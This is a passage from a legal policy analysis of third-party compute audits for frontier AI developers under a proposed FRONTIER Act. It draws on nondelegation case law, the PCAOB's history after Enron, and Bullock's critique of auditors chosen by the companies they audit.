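An auditor's files may be useful evidence after the audit is finished. In *United States v. Arthur Young & Co.* (1984), the Supreme Court let the IRS obtain an accounting firm's working papers about a client's taxes. The Court refused to create a privilege for them, reasoning that an independent auditor owes a duty to the public as well as to the client. Commerce could use the same argument to subpoena a compute auditor's calculations, if it had subpoena power and the auditor had kept them. Northfield could leave the auditor with almost no files by requiring it to do all the work on Northfield's premises and keep no copies.

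### How much power an auditor may hold

A separate line of cases limits Congress's ability to give public power to private bodies. In *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the largest coal producers, together with a majority of miners, set working hours for the whole industry. The Court called this "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form", because the producers could use that power against their competitors. Four years later, the Court upheld a revised coal law in which boards of producers proposed prices and a federal commission could approve, reject or change them.

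Courts still largely decide cases on that distinction. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Court upheld a fund that subsidizes phone and internet service, although a private company calculates how much money the fund needs. The company advises the Federal Communications Commission, which makes the decision.

The hardest recent disputes have come from horseracing, where Congress let a private authority write and enforce national safety rules under FTC supervision. In 2024 the Fifth Circuit objected that the authority could investigate and punish people before the FTC became involved. Two other appeals courts upheld the law. In June 2025 the Supreme Court set aside the Fifth Circuit's decision and told that court to reconsider in light of *Consumers' Research*.

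The FRONTIER Act's IVOs stay within this limit. They examine a company, recommend changes and refer suspected violations to prosecutors, but only the Secretary of Commerce can halt a model and only a court can impose a penalty. A compute audit should follow the same pattern. If a statute made the auditor's figure final, so that Northfield became a frontier developer as soon as its auditor reported 1.01 × 10^26, a private firm would in effect be deciding who had to obey the law. Commerce should review the figure and make its own decision, which Northfield could challenge.

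Congress dealt with the same problem in finance by creating the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2002. The energy company Enron had collapsed the year before, after years of false accounts that its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved. In a single year, Enron had paid Andersen about $25 million for the audit and another $27 million for consulting and other work. Congress gave the board the power to register the firms that audit public companies, set standards for them, inspect their work and punish bad audits, under the oversight of the Securities and Exchange Commission.

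The board is legally a nonprofit corporation, but when an accounting firm challenged it in *Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB* (2010), both sides agreed that it was part of the government for constitutional purposes. The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that the board's members had too much protection from dismissal, removed that protection and let the board continue. An AI audit board modeled on it would have to obey the Fourth Amendment like any agency, but it could hold powers that a purely private body could not.

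In 2023, its inspectors concluded that auditors had signed off without enough evidence in 46% of the audits inspected. The board picks many of those audits because they look risky, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. Even so, these were established firms with detailed standards and a regulator that they knew might check their work, whereas the yearly auditors in the July text would be neither licensed nor inspected.

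### Bullock's criticism and the case for private auditors

Bullock, a research fellow at LawAI, expects that if AI companies pay auditors whom nobody supervises, the auditors will compete to cause their customers the least trouble. He thinks companies will avoid auditors who approve everything only for fear of being sued after a disaster. He is criticizing the Illinois system, but he considers the act itself well designed and attributes the problem to the state's limited capacity to run a complicated program for companies based elsewhere. The Gujarat results support his prediction more strongly than any evidence from AI so far.

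Bullock proposes federal licensing and rule-writing. The evidence from Gujarat suggests that these are necessary but won't be enough while the company still picks the auditor. Bullock acknowledges that a federal system depends on the Commerce Department wanting to run it well, and in July he doubted that the department's leaders would make it a priority.

The July text gives an IVO reason to be careful. The Under Secretary must revoke its license if models it approved turn out to be inadequately protected, unless the IVO had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix. But the bill also shields IVOs from almost all lawsuits over catastrophic harm. An injured person would have to prove willful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence, so carelessness alone would seldom make an IVO liable.

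Bullock's other criticism is about enforcement. Under the June draft, the government could penalize a developer for failing to hire an auditor or for withholding records, but it was not clear that the developer had to do anything about what the auditor found. The sponsors later reworked the draft into the FRONTIER Act. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, Bullock called it the best AI safety bill introduced anywhere but said it still had flaws.

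The July text closes only part of the gap. A very large developer has 14 days to tell its IVO what it will do about each recommendation. The IVO then has a week to give its opinion of the answer, and the developer must send that opinion to Commerce. The bill's list of penalized violations does not include ignoring a recommendation, so a developer could reply on time that it intended to do nothing. Commerce could write rules on when corrective action is mandatory, but a company would probably challenge them in court, and clear words in the statute would be much safer.

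The main argument for private auditors is that they can hire specialists more easily than Commerce can. Commerce would need people who can read a scheduler log and recognize a disguised training job, and it would have to compete for them with companies that pay far more. Private audit firms can offer higher salaries and spread specialists across several clients. A developer may also speak more freely to an auditor bound by confidentiality than to an official who could give the file to a prosecutor. The Future of Privacy Forum describes independent verification as a middle ground between companies assessing themselves and the government reviewing them directly. OpenAI supports mandatory third-party reviews, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

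These are good reasons to let private firms do most of the counting, but they don't justify letting developers choose the firms. The government would also still need some engineers. An agency with no technical staff could not tell a good audit of Northfield from a bad one, and could not do the recounts that kept Gujarat's auditors honest. Recounts need a much smaller team than auditing every developer would, so they are a sensible first use of the few specialists Commerce can hire.
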